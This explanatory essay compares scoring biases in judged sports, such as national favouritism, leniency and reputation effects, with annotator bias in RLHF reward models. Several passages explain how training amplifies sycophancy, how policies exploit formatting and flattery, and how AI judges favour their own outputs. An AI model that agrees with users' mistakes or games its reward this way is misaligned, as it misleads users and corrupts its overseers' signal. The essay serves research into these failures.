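# What biases in judged sports reveal about learning rewards from subjective expert scores

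## How judges' scores and expert labels become a reward

In figure skating, gymnastics, diving, ski jumping and several other sports, a panel of experts marks each performance (one routine, jump, dive or programme), and the marks decide all or most of the result. These marks are opinions expressed as numbers, and researchers have spent decades looking for errors in them. For gymnastics, *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) lists judges giving higher marks to compatriots and to whoever performs last, and moving their marks towards those of other judges when they can see them.

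Developers of AI systems such as chatbots have a related problem, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. Instead, they ask people to judge answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people judging the answers err in some regular way, training will push the chatbot towards the same error. Sport has a long public record, which AI development mostly lacks, of how expert judges err and of what happened when federations changed the rules.

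### How a panel arrives at a score

Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in a companion paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared artistic swimming, diving, dressage, figure skating, freestyle skiing, freestyle snowboard, gymnastics and ski jumping. In all eight sports, each judge gives a mark within a fixed range, where the top mark stands for a perfect performance. Judges follow written guidelines that credit good execution and subtract points for mistakes. A rule then combines their marks. Panels range from three judges at some snowboard and skiing events to nine in figure skating. Most judges are unpaid volunteers with other jobs.

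The simplest case is ski jumping, where five judges give one mark each. Figure skating is more elaborate. Under the rules of the ISU, the sport's world governing body, every jump, spin or other element has a base value, a number of points fixed in advance for its difficulty. The judges add a grade of execution for how well the skater did it, now on a scale from -5 to +5. The scoring system drops the highest and lowest grades, averages the rest (a trimmed mean) and adds the result to the base value. Judges also mark the programme's overall presentation from 0.25 to 10 in quarter-point steps.

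### How preference labels become a reward model

The people who judge AI responses are called annotators. Developers who need judgments on medicine or law look for expert annotators, who know the subject. An annotator records a preference label, which can be a rating of a single response, say from 1 to 5, or a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Annotators often state how strongly they prefer the better response, but many developers discard the strength and keep only the choice.

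A reward model is a model that predicts such labels. Its builders usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. There are two common ways to fit it. With ratings they can use regression, and adjust the model until its number comes as close as possible to the annotator's. With comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

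P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward option to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. The loss for each labelled pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss, which raises the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices.

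The same formula can rank sports teams, and it suits a league because every team plays many matches. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that a typical response is compared with only one other response, once. That is far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response, so the model has to rely on features that recur across thousands of responses, such as a correct calculation, a polite opening or a bulleted list. Most of the averaging in a reward model is therefore across similar responses, rather than across judges of a single performance as in a sports panel.

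Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators both rate and compare the same responses. When two responses had received the same rating for helpfulness, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. But reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, the best regression model scored 93.0 and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Starting the Bradley–Terry training from the regression model raised that to 93.7.

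The last step is to train the policy, the AI system meant to earn the reward. It produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the original system. A method called best-of-N saves compute by skipping this training. The system writes N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

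### One error model for both

A single line can describe the mark that a judge gives a dive and the rating that an annotator gives a response:

mark = true quality + judge's leniency + bias + noise

True quality is the mark a judge would give by applying the rules perfectly. Leniency is a judge's tendency to mark everyone high or everyone low. Bias is the part of the mark that depends on a feature of the performance or its author that shouldn't count, such as a skater's nationality or the length of a chatbot's answer. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of blinking at the wrong moment or misreading a sentence.

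Noise is the easiest to deal with because averaging reduces it. If each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the judges' errors are independent, the noise in the average of nine marks has a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of nine, or about 0.17 points.

Leniency needs a different remedy. Comparing two items marked by the same judge cancels it, which is one good reason to collect preference labels in pairs. If two dives are worth 8.0 and 7.8, a generous judge who adds 0.5 to everything gives them 8.5 and 8.3, and a strict judge who subtracts 0.5 gives them 7.5 and 7.3. Both get the order and the gap right. But if the strict judge marks only the first dive and the generous judge only the second, the scores are 7.5 and 8.3, and the worse dive wins. A regression model fitted to ratings doesn't cancel leniency, so if a generous annotator happens to rate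 most of the medical answers, the model can come to score medical answers too high.

Gymnastics officials hold judges to a stricter standard than a reward model needs to meet. Mercier and Heiniger report that the international federation, the FIG, regards a judge who ranks every gymnast correctly but is always too generous as a bad judge, because that judge isn't applying the code. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly if it is used to pick the best of several.

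Neither remedy corrects a bias that many judges share. Suppose a famous skater deserves 8.0 and an unknown rival deserves 8.1. Every judge scores both and unintentionally adds 0.3 for fame. Comparing the two scores doesn't cancel the 0.3, because only the famous skater receives it. With the same noise as before, a single judge ranks the wrong skater first about 61% of the time, a panel of nine 80%, and a panel of a hundred 99.8%. Larger panels are wrong more often because averaging removes the noise that sometimes produced the right ranking.

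In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about annotators who work under stress. They add that the annotators need not influence each other. If their errors are independent but biased in the same direction, averaging more labels does not remove the bias. If the errors are also correlated, each further label adds less new information, so the average is less precise as well as biased. This arithmetic holds whatever causes the bias. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not measure how large the effect of stress is.

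Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right when the judges may share a bias. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method for checking labels, opens with an annotator who prefers the longer of two responses even though it is wrong. Two further checks agree with the annotator, but their agreement alone doesn't show whether the label is right or the checks share the annotator's bias toward length. A rule that treats the checks as independent evidence will accept the wrong label, with more confidence after each check that agrees.

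In seven of their eight sports, Heiniger and Mercier found that judges disagree most about mediocre performances and least about excellent ones (and, where the sport has them, disastrous ones). An error of 0.3 is therefore a worse lapse on a routine worth 9.6 than on one worth 5.0, so it helps to state the size of a bias in units of the within-performance standard deviation, which measures the spread of judges' marks for the same performance. The exception was dressage, where judges disagree more as the riding gets better. Heiniger and Mercier take this as a sign that the judges have no common idea of what good dressage is.

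### Why training against the score makes a shared bias worse

A judging bias of 0.3 in sport shifts a competitor's score by 0.3, but a small bias in a reward can come to dominate a policy's output once the policy trains against it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the idealised form of the training, the best policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. β measures how strongly the training pushes towards higher reward.

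Suppose that half of a system's answers agree with the user's mistake and half correct it, and that annotators pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of about 0.5. If all answers of each kind earn the same reward, then with β at 1 the trained policy agrees with the mistake 62% of the time, the same rate as the annotators. With β at 4 it agrees 88% of the time, and with β at 10 more than 99%. The labels are the same in each case, but training moves more probability towards the higher-scoring answers as β rises, and it doesn't separate the part of the reward that reflects quality from the part that reflects bias.

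The paper's general result is that training makes a feature more common exactly when the feature has a positive covariance with exp(β × reward) among the original system's responses. If the original system almost never shows the feature, training therefore has little to amplify. Most annotators can also prefer agreeing answers without those answers getting a higher average reward, because the Bradley–Terry model works in log-odds, where one lopsided loss can outweigh several narrow wins. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of comparisons overall but have the lower average reward.

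To measure how often rewards favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, when best-of-N selection was applied, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The danger therefore depends on the direction of the reward's error and not on optimisation pressure alone, since harder optimisation makes the system more truthful where the reward favours correction.

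The reward model may also exaggerate the annotators' preferences before any policy is trained against it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training comparisons, then tested reward models on pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. In the training data, when one of two responses was heavy with jargon and the other wasn't, annotators chose the jargon-heavy one only 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten jargon pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Annotators chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time in the training data, while models chose it 89.5% of the time in the test. That gap doesn't by itself show exaggeration, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and on the test pairs the human judges liked lists nearly as much as the models did.

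Unlike a skater, who can't change nationality through training, a policy can easily put every answer into bullet points or open every answer with praise, so it can benefit fully from a bias toward these features each time. Earning a high score through flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well is known as reward hacking, and a bias shared by most annotators is one such flaw.

### What sport can measure, and what it can't

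Heiniger and Mercier's data from 2013 to 2017 contain 133,777 marks for 19,111 dives, or seven per dive, and 228,420 marks for 5,076 skating performances, or 45 per performance. Because each performance has several marks, a researcher can subtract the other judges' marks from a single judge's mark to cancel out the performance's true quality. The judge's and athlete's nationalities are recorded, so the researcher can then check whether the difference is larger when they match. Where organisers draw the starting order by lot, position is unrelated to ability, so any link between position and marks needs another explanation. Federations also change their rules on known dates, which lets researchers compare marks under different rules. Figure skating, for example, made judges' marks anonymous after a scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics and ended the anonymity after the 2014 Games.

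Judged sports usually have no true score, so Heiniger and Mercier use the panel's median as a stand-in. One rogue judge has little effect on the median, but if all nine judges add 0.3 for fame, the median also rises by 0.3 and none of them appears biased. In gymnastics, officials sometimes review the video and set a more careful score. Mercier and Heiniger found that two to seven people do this, that some groups average their marks while others talk until they agree, and that the reviewers may know the original judges and the marks they gave. Even with this review, a judge who was right when the rest of the panel was wrong can be treated as the one in error.

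Sports data are therefore strong evidence of how one judge differs from colleagues, but weaker evidence of biases that all judges share. Shared biases show up only when chance or an experimenter decides who performs under which conditions, as when the starting order is drawn at random. AI developers have an advantage in some fields because they can check annotators' labels against a proof checker or software tests, but they have no such standard for essays, advice or research plans.

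### How judges differ from annotators

| | Sports judges | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the result | Their own country may be competing | Usually none in which response wins |
| Publicity | Many federations publish individual marks | Most labels stay private |
| Viewing | Live, with replay for some elements | The text stays on the screen |
| Form of judgment | A mark on a fixed scale | Most often a choice between two responses |
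| Judges per item | Three to nine | Often one, sometimes three to five |

We can't assume that biases in AI annotation are as large as those in judged sports, because sports judges have a national stake in the results. In gymnastics, national federations submit the names from which organisers draw the execution judges, and few annotators have anything comparable to gain. Annotators' biases are more likely to concern the text than its author. Lambert lists flattery, length, formatting and giving too much weight to how a response begins.

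The other differences mostly make annotators harder to study. Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available to researchers don't reliably identify who gave which label, and without that nobody can estimate an annotator's leniency or follow one annotator through a working day. When a pair of responses has only one label, researchers also can't measure how far annotators disagree about it. A skating federation can calculate how far its judges disagree about any programme, but the owner of a typical preference dataset would first have to pay for more labels.

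### How far experts agree on preference labels

When several people do label the same pair, they often disagree. Wang and colleagues had three to five paid annotators judge most pairs on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average was a tie, 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. Removing the labels that disagree most will always raise agreement, so the later figures reflect the filter as much as the annotators. The filter also discards the best label whenever the outlier was the only annotator to spot a mistake.

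Those annotators judged everyday requests. For specialist work, the best recent figures come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one. They scored alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. To check a label, the study compared it with the scores of two researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

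Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among researchers who reported strong confidence, from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made with strong confidence in which the two proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that humans agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested reached 60%.

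The 77% therefore measures agreement on the clear cases, and even there some of the disagreement comes from differences in leniency. The estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so a strict researcher may have scored one proposal in a pair and a generous one the other. Baig and colleagues think this lowers the figure slightly. When they counted only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The error model predicts such an increase, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified, and a six-point difference in so small a sample could easily be chance.

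The rate at which experts agree doesn't show how accurate they are, because they may share a bias. If two experts each pick the better of two proposals 87% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree about 77% of the time. Two experts who both favor fashionable topics could agree just as often and be right much less.

The recorded discussions partly explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. More labels or a second reading can reduce this noise. In 23% the researchers held different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Averaging the labels in these cases gives a compromise between views of what good research is, and a reward model fitted to the result would learn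 the mixture of views held by whichever ten people the developers hired.

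## Favouring one's own side

The best-studied bias in judged sport is national favouritism, a judge's tendency to give compatriots higher marks than they deserve. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 34 statistical studies of this bias, 28 of which reported at least some sign of it.

### How researchers isolate it

Comparing averages exaggerates the bias. At the 2022 Winter Olympics, snowboarding judges gave compatriots an average of 52.4 points out of 100 and everyone else 50.2. Some of that gap could be favouritism, but countries that supply judges may also have better snowboarders. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) compared different judges' marks for the same run, which reduced the gap from 2.2 points to 0.36.

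The comparison takes the form of a regression:

mark = performance effect + judge effect + b × same country + error

The performance effect is a separate number for each performance, representing the level the whole panel gave it, so it removes differences in how well the athletes did. The judge effect is a separate number for each judge and accounts for how lenient that judge is. "Same country" equals 1 if the judge and the athlete share a nationality and 0 otherwise, so b is the average number of extra points a compatriot receives. The error is the remainder of the score.

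Suppose a French judge gives a French skater 8.6, which is 0.4 above the other judges' average of 8.2. If that judge usually scores foreign skaters 0.1 above the other judges' average, then 0.1 of the gap is leniency and 0.3 is favouritism. The regression makes this comparison for every judge at once and averages the results.

Half of the 34 studies did not account for how lenient each judge was, so a generous judge could look biased and a strict one could look fair. Twelve of the other 17 used regressions that controlled for leniency and several other influences together, and all twelve found significant favouritism, though not in every discipline.

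Because b measures only the difference between the compatriot's marks and those of the other judges, the performance effect absorbs the rise if the others raise their marks too, perhaps as part of a deal. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, argues that such studies therefore understate what a figure skater gains from having a compatriot on the panel. A judge who sincerely prefers the style that coaches teach at home can also produce the same b as a judge who cheats, so b does not reveal a motive.

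### How large it is in each sport

In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) analysed 16 figure skating events from the two seasons before the 2002 scandal. Judges placed compatriots 0.45 within-performance standard deviations higher than the other judges did. A bias that large can be detected in only 20 to 25 performances, because over 20 performances the average of one judge's deviations has a standard error of about 1/√20, or 0.22, which is half the bias. But on a panel of nine, one such judge would raise a simple average by only 0.05 standard deviations. He also found that judges seemed to adjust their bias to the stakes, to how closely people were watching and to how subjective the mark was.

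Emerson, Seltzer and Lin (2009), in *Assessing Judging Bias*, found significant favouritism among diving judges at the 2000 Olympics after allowing for leniency. Sandberg's 2018 study also found favouritism among dressage judges. According to Braeunig's review, dressage judges also favoured horses from their own country, but gave no additional bonus when both horse and rider were compatriots. Sandberg found no link between a judge's bias and measures of nationalism in the judge's country, and no difference between men and women. Braeunig puts the bias at 13% to 50% of the within-performance standard deviation across the studies that allow a comparison, which cover figure skating, ski jumping and dressage.

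Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* describes a 2022 study by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski of 76,775 marks from 203 ski jumping competitions between 2010 and 2017. Among the twelve countries with the most data, judges from all but Norway and Finland favoured their own jumpers. Russian judges gave compatriots an extra 0.22 points, about 0.7 of the within-performance standard deviation of 0.3. Judges from countries that scored worse on an international corruption index were more biased. The other judges did not mark a jumper significantly differently when the panel included the jumper's compatriot, according to the abstract in the University of Tübingen's *International media features study on professional ski jumping*.

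Lyngstad, Harkonen and Ronneberg (2020), in *Nationalistic bias in sport performance evaluations*, confirmed the bias in World Cup ski jumping but judged it too small to have much effect on who wins. This is consistent with the other figures, because the scoring drops the highest and lowest of the five marks and the distance jumped adds points that no judge controls. The bias matters when the margin is very small. In December 2020, the Norwegian jumper Halvor Egner Granerud missed a world title by half a point, which is the smallest step in a judge's mark.

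In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) analysed about 106,000 marks from 21 competitions, including 2,636 that judges gave to compatriots. They used the panel's median in place of the performance effect and expressed the bias as a multiple of the typical judging error for a routine of that quality. In men's artistic gymnastics, the typical error is 0.31 points on a routine worth 7.0 but only 0.09 on one worth 9.5.

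| Discipline | Marks for compatriots | Bias, all gymnasts | Bias, top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 909 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Rhythmic | 405 | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Women's artistic | 522 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 257 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | 343 | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

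For the best men, a bias of 0.68 comes to between 0.06 and 0.15 points, or about a tenth of the judges' total deductions. The standard errors for trampoline and acrobatics are small enough to make an average bias above about 0.05 in trampoline, or 0.16 in acrobatics, unlikely, so the results there aren't due to a lack of data. Heiniger and Mercier don't explain why these two disciplines differ.

They also tested whether judges mark down their compatriots' closest rivals and found no significant effect in any discipline. Braeunig notes that in a later version of the analysis they did find a significant effect in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5% to 7% of the standard deviation.

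Bias varied widely between judges, and some favoured compatriots by two or three times the typical error. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had an average bias of 0.71 and Dutch judges −0.12, but a few extreme individuals accounted for part of the gap. Both countries had good and bad judges, so a judge's nationality is a poor guide to how biased that judge is.

To see whether the bias changed results, Heiniger and Mercier recalculated finals in artistic gymnastics without the marks judges gave to gymnasts from their own country. In the all-around finals, where such marks are hard to avoid, the ranking changed 42% of the time, but only one podium changed. The 42% overstates the effect of favouritism, because removing any judge's marks would sometimes reorder gymnasts with nearly equal scores.

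Figure skating judges still favour their compatriots. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports an analysis by Lev Akabas of Sportico, a sports business publication, which found that 49 of the 59 judges who marked compatriots at the 2026 Winter Olympics favoured them. If each judge had been equally likely to score above or below the rest of the panel, the chance of a count that high would be about one in seven million. The count doesn't adjust for how lenient each judge is in general, but generous judges should be about as common as strict ones, so leniency would pull the count towards half.

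According to Akabas's summary for KFGO, a radio station, judges gave skaters from their own country an average bonus of 1.93 points in the short programme and 3.34 in the long one. In a simple average of nine judges, 3.34 extra points from one judge would add 0.37 to the score. In the free dance, 14 of the 15 couples with a judge from their own country got an above-average mark from that judge. Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 10,000 people had petitioned officials to investigate the result of the event, which included the free dance. NBC Boston reported a gap of five to seven points in the long programmes at the 2018 Olympics, but that figure compares skaters from the judge's country with other skaters, who may have performed differently, so it can't show that the bias has fallen.

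### Why judges favour compatriots

Braeunig's Olympic study tests whether judges favour compatriots because both came up through the same national clubs and learned to value the same things. Figure skating judges start in local clubs and rise through a national federation, while snowboarders and their judges mix internationally from early on. At the 2022 Games, 46 skating judges gave compatriots an extra 0.27 points per element and 0.11 per programme component, the broader marks for qualities such as composition. Eight snowboarding judges gave compatriots an extra 0.36 points on a 100-point scale. In standardised units, the bias was 0.12 in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding.

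Those units make the contrast look larger than it is. Braeunig divided each bias by the spread of all marks in the sport, which is 28 points in snowboarding because a rider who falls can lose most of the score. Judges differ much less on a single run. In freeski halfpipe, a similar event with the same scale, two judges' marks for the same run typically differ by about 2.4 points, which implies a within-performance standard deviation of about 2. Divided by that figure, the snowboarding bias would be nearer 0.17 than 0.01. It may still be smaller than the bias in skating, but not by a factor of ten.

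Braeunig acknowledges that the two sports also differ in other ways. National federations nominate skating judges, while the international federation appoints snowboarding judges, and the skating rules are far more complicated. Time pressure is probably not the main cause, because skating judges mark elements within seconds and components after the routine, yet the standardised bias is the same for both. Subjectivity alone also looks like a weaker explanation, because it would produce more bias in snowboarding, where more is left to the judge's taste.

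Judges can favour compatriots without giving any mark that would look wrong on its own. Braeunig describes an old proposal by Campbell and Galbraith that judges who hesitate between two marks give compatriots the higher one. A fair judge would round up about half the time, so always rounding up adds half a step on average. Programme components are marked in steps of 0.25, so the proposal predicts a bonus of 0.125, and the measured bonus was 0.11. In ski jumping it predicts 0.25, close to the 0.22 measured for the Russian judges. It fits elements less well, predicting 0.5 when the measured bonus was 0.27.

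### What plays the part of nationality for annotators

Annotators seldom have a compatriot to favour, but they can have other ties to the people whose work they score. The closest parallel is expert review of research proposals. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, a study of whether dropping extreme marks limits favouritism by freeski judges, cite evidence that applicants for research grants are more likely to succeed if they share an affiliation with a panel member. An annotator who rates research plans could similarly favour those from a former laboratory or employer.

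Judges can also favour athletes from other countries that share their culture, language or politics. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, in *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias*, found that ski jumping judges give better marks to jumpers from culturally similar countries, and Krumer and colleagues cite similar results for voting in the Eurovision Song Contest. Three of the studies in Braeunig's review that allowed for leniency found that figure skating judges during the Cold War favoured athletes from their own political bloc or marked down those from the other one.

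This bias can affect a label only if the annotator can tell which side a response is on. Hiding the author's name helps stop annotators from favouring their own employer. Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare responses from two AI models, hides the models' names from users during the comparison. But anonymity does little against bias towards a political side or school of thought, because annotators can infer the politics of an essay on rent control, or the school of thought behind a research plan, from the text itself. We should therefore expect more bias from politics and schools of thought than from employers, except where a laboratory has a recognisable style.

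School of thought is also the hardest to classify as a bias. A skater's nationality is irrelevant to the quality of a jump, but an economist's school is partly a set of beliefs about which arguments are good, and a developer who hires the economist is paying for those beliefs. Baig and colleagues recorded AI safety researchers disagreeing about proposals, and many of the disagreements came from different factual beliefs or priorities. If a proof or an experiment can settle the question, a leaning that remains afterwards is an error. Otherwise the developer has to decide whose judgment the reward model should learn.

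The sports regression carries over to pairs of responses with small changes:

log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B) + b × (own side A − own side B)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, and "own side A" is 1 if response A comes from the annotator's side and 0 if not. The judge effect drops out because leniency cancels in a comparison. If A comes from the annotator's side and B doesn't, the annotator's log-odds of choosing A rise by b.

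To estimate b, a developer needs labels from annotators on different sides, but they needn't all judge the same pairs. If the developer assigns pairs at random, each group sees pairs of the same quality on average, so a difference in how often the groups choose one side's responses is evidence of a leaning. This is much cheaper than a panel of nine, but the developer has to record who gave each label and which side that person is on. Public datasets often don't include even the annotator's identity, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. If every annotator is on the same side, more data won't separate b from quality, just as the marks of nine French judges couldn't separate bias from skill when a French skater competed against a foreign one.

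### How the make-up of the annotator pool matters

Suppose response B is better than response A by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which is in log-odds, and some annotators favour A's source by 0.45 on the same scale. The 0.45 for figure skating was in standard deviations, but the effect is similar in either unit. If a judge's errors on two performances are independent and normally distributed, a bias of 0.45 standard deviations gives the favoured side a 62% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, compared with 61% for a bias of 0.45 in log-odds.

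For annotators with the leaning, A is ahead by 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so they choose A 56% of the time. The others choose A 45% of the time. The result depends on how many of each kind the developer has hired. The last column of the table shows the effect of the idealised training from the previous section, with β at 10, on a policy that initially gives answers like A and answers like B equally often.

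| Annotators who favour A's source | Labels that choose A | B's lead in reward | Answers like A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.20 | 12% |
| One in nine | 46% | 0.15 | 18% |
| Half | 51% | −0.02 | 56% |
| All | 56% | −0.25 | 92% |

When one annotator in nine is biased, the same proportion as one home judge on a skating panel, B still wins on average, but the bias cuts its lead by a quarter and raises the share of worse answers after training from 12% to 18%. A overtakes B when about 44% of annotators are biased, and wins narrowly when half are.

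Sports federations limit how many judges come from one country. On the freeski panels that Krumer and colleagues studied, for instance, every judge must come from a different country. A developer who recruits experts through one university department or one professional network has no such limit, and may end up near the bottom of the table. The share of experts from one group also matters among the people who label a particular kind of prompt, because a pool can be balanced overall while every question about monetary policy goes to economists of the same school.

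### AI judges and overrated models

Developers also use AI models to supply preference labels, and one model may supply all of them. If that model favours A's source, so does the whole pool of labels. Li and colleagues (2025), cited in *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found that AI judges can favour responses that they or closely related models wrote. Their explanation is that models train on text from other models and so may come to prefer it.

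The sports method suits this self-preference well because the identity of every judge is known. A developer can have several AI models rate the same responses, including ones the models wrote, and fit the regression with "same country" replaced by "same model or family". The performance effect is essential because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. Only a comparison with other judges' ratings of the same answers can separate quality from favouritism. The judges need to come from different families, or a preference they share will look like quality.

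Zhu and colleagues studied a related fault in reward models, which give some AI models' responses higher scores than people's preferences justify. They had five reward models score responses to 805 prompts and compared the average scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena. The site turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

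expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Reward scores generally rose with Elo ratings, but a few models scored much higher than their ratings would predict. One of them, a small Google model that other developers had trained further on preferences, sometimes outscored much stronger models. The overrated models had all been through preference training, so they may have learned features that reward models overvalue, which would be closer to reward hacking than to favouritism.

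Zhu and colleagues measured the fault by comparing two win rates for the overrated model against a reference model, the expected rate and the rate implied by the reward scores. They calculated the mismatch by dividing the difference by the larger of the expected rate and one minus that rate. For example, a model rated 100 points below its opponent should win 36% of the time. If a reward model's scores imply 80%, the mismatch is (0.80 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.69. The five reward models had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.64.

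CHARM corrects an overrated model's scores by adding the same number to all of them, in practice a negative one, so that the model's win rate matches the expected one. The reward model then trains on 20,000 pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labelled according to the corrected scores. On the chat questions in RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the reward model with the largest mismatch improved from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training it on uncorrected labels gave 68.9%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The reward model with the smallest mismatch did not benefit, and its average over the whole test fell by 0.3 points. We would expect this if CHARM removes a specific bias and doesn't improve judgment in general.

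Sports researchers have proposed much the same remedy, subtracting the average national bias from the marks judges give compatriots. Braeunig objects that the bias varies too much from one mark to the next. CHARM's correction has the same weakness, because it subtracts as much from the overrated model's best answer as from an answer that scored well only for its style. It also assumes that Chatbot Arena votes are right. If voters favour confident answers or long lists, a reward model can match their win rates perfectly and still have the same bias.

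## Reputation, difficulty and other signals of expected quality

Judges also favour performers whom they expect to do well. A gymnastics move is over quickly, and a judge who missed the position of a foot still has to decide whether to deduct for it. The judge can guess from the gymnast's name, team or planned routine. Successful gymnasts usually make fewer mistakes, so the guess will often be right, which makes this bias easier to defend than favouring compatriots.

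A simple formula describes a judge who combines observation with expectation:

estimate = w × what the judge saw + (1 − w) × what the judge expected

Suppose noise in the judge's view has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and skaters' performances vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate estimate then gives what the judge sees a weight of w = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8 and the judge's expectation a weight of 0.2. If a judge expects 8.5 from a champion and 7.5 from a newcomer, and sees both skate at 8.0, the champion gets 8.1 and the newcomer 7.9. A judge with a poorer view should rely more on expectation, so reputation ought to affect scores most where quality is hardest to see.

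### Fame, team order and earlier rounds

*The name game*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, tested whether a skater's name affects how judges score her. It appears to report the same experiment as Findlay and Ste-Marie (2004). Judges watched the short programmes of fourteen women, each known to some of the judges but not to others. Judges who knew a skater placed her higher (t = 2.43, p < 0.05) and gave her higher marks for technical merit and artistic impression. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they identified the elements or in how much they deducted for errors. Judges who knew a skater therefore seem to have seen much the same performance as the others but rated it higher.

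The experimenters could not control which judges knew which skaters. A judge who knows a skater may come from the same region or may have seen the programme before, and either could raise the mark even if reputation had no effect.

Coaches in team gymnastics traditionally put their weakest gymnast first and their best last, so researchers can manipulate judges' expectations more cleanly there by changing the order. In *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*, Tran (2004) describes how John Scheer of the University of Nebraska made two versions of a 1973 college meet, with each team's first and fourth gymnasts swapped. Nationally certified judges gave a significant advantage to whoever appeared fourth. In a similar test in 1978, Ansorge, Scheer and colleagues had ten certified judges score videotaped routines in two sessions 48 hours apart. Forty gymnasts appeared first for their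 team in one session and fifth in the other, and their routines scored significantly higher when shown fifth.

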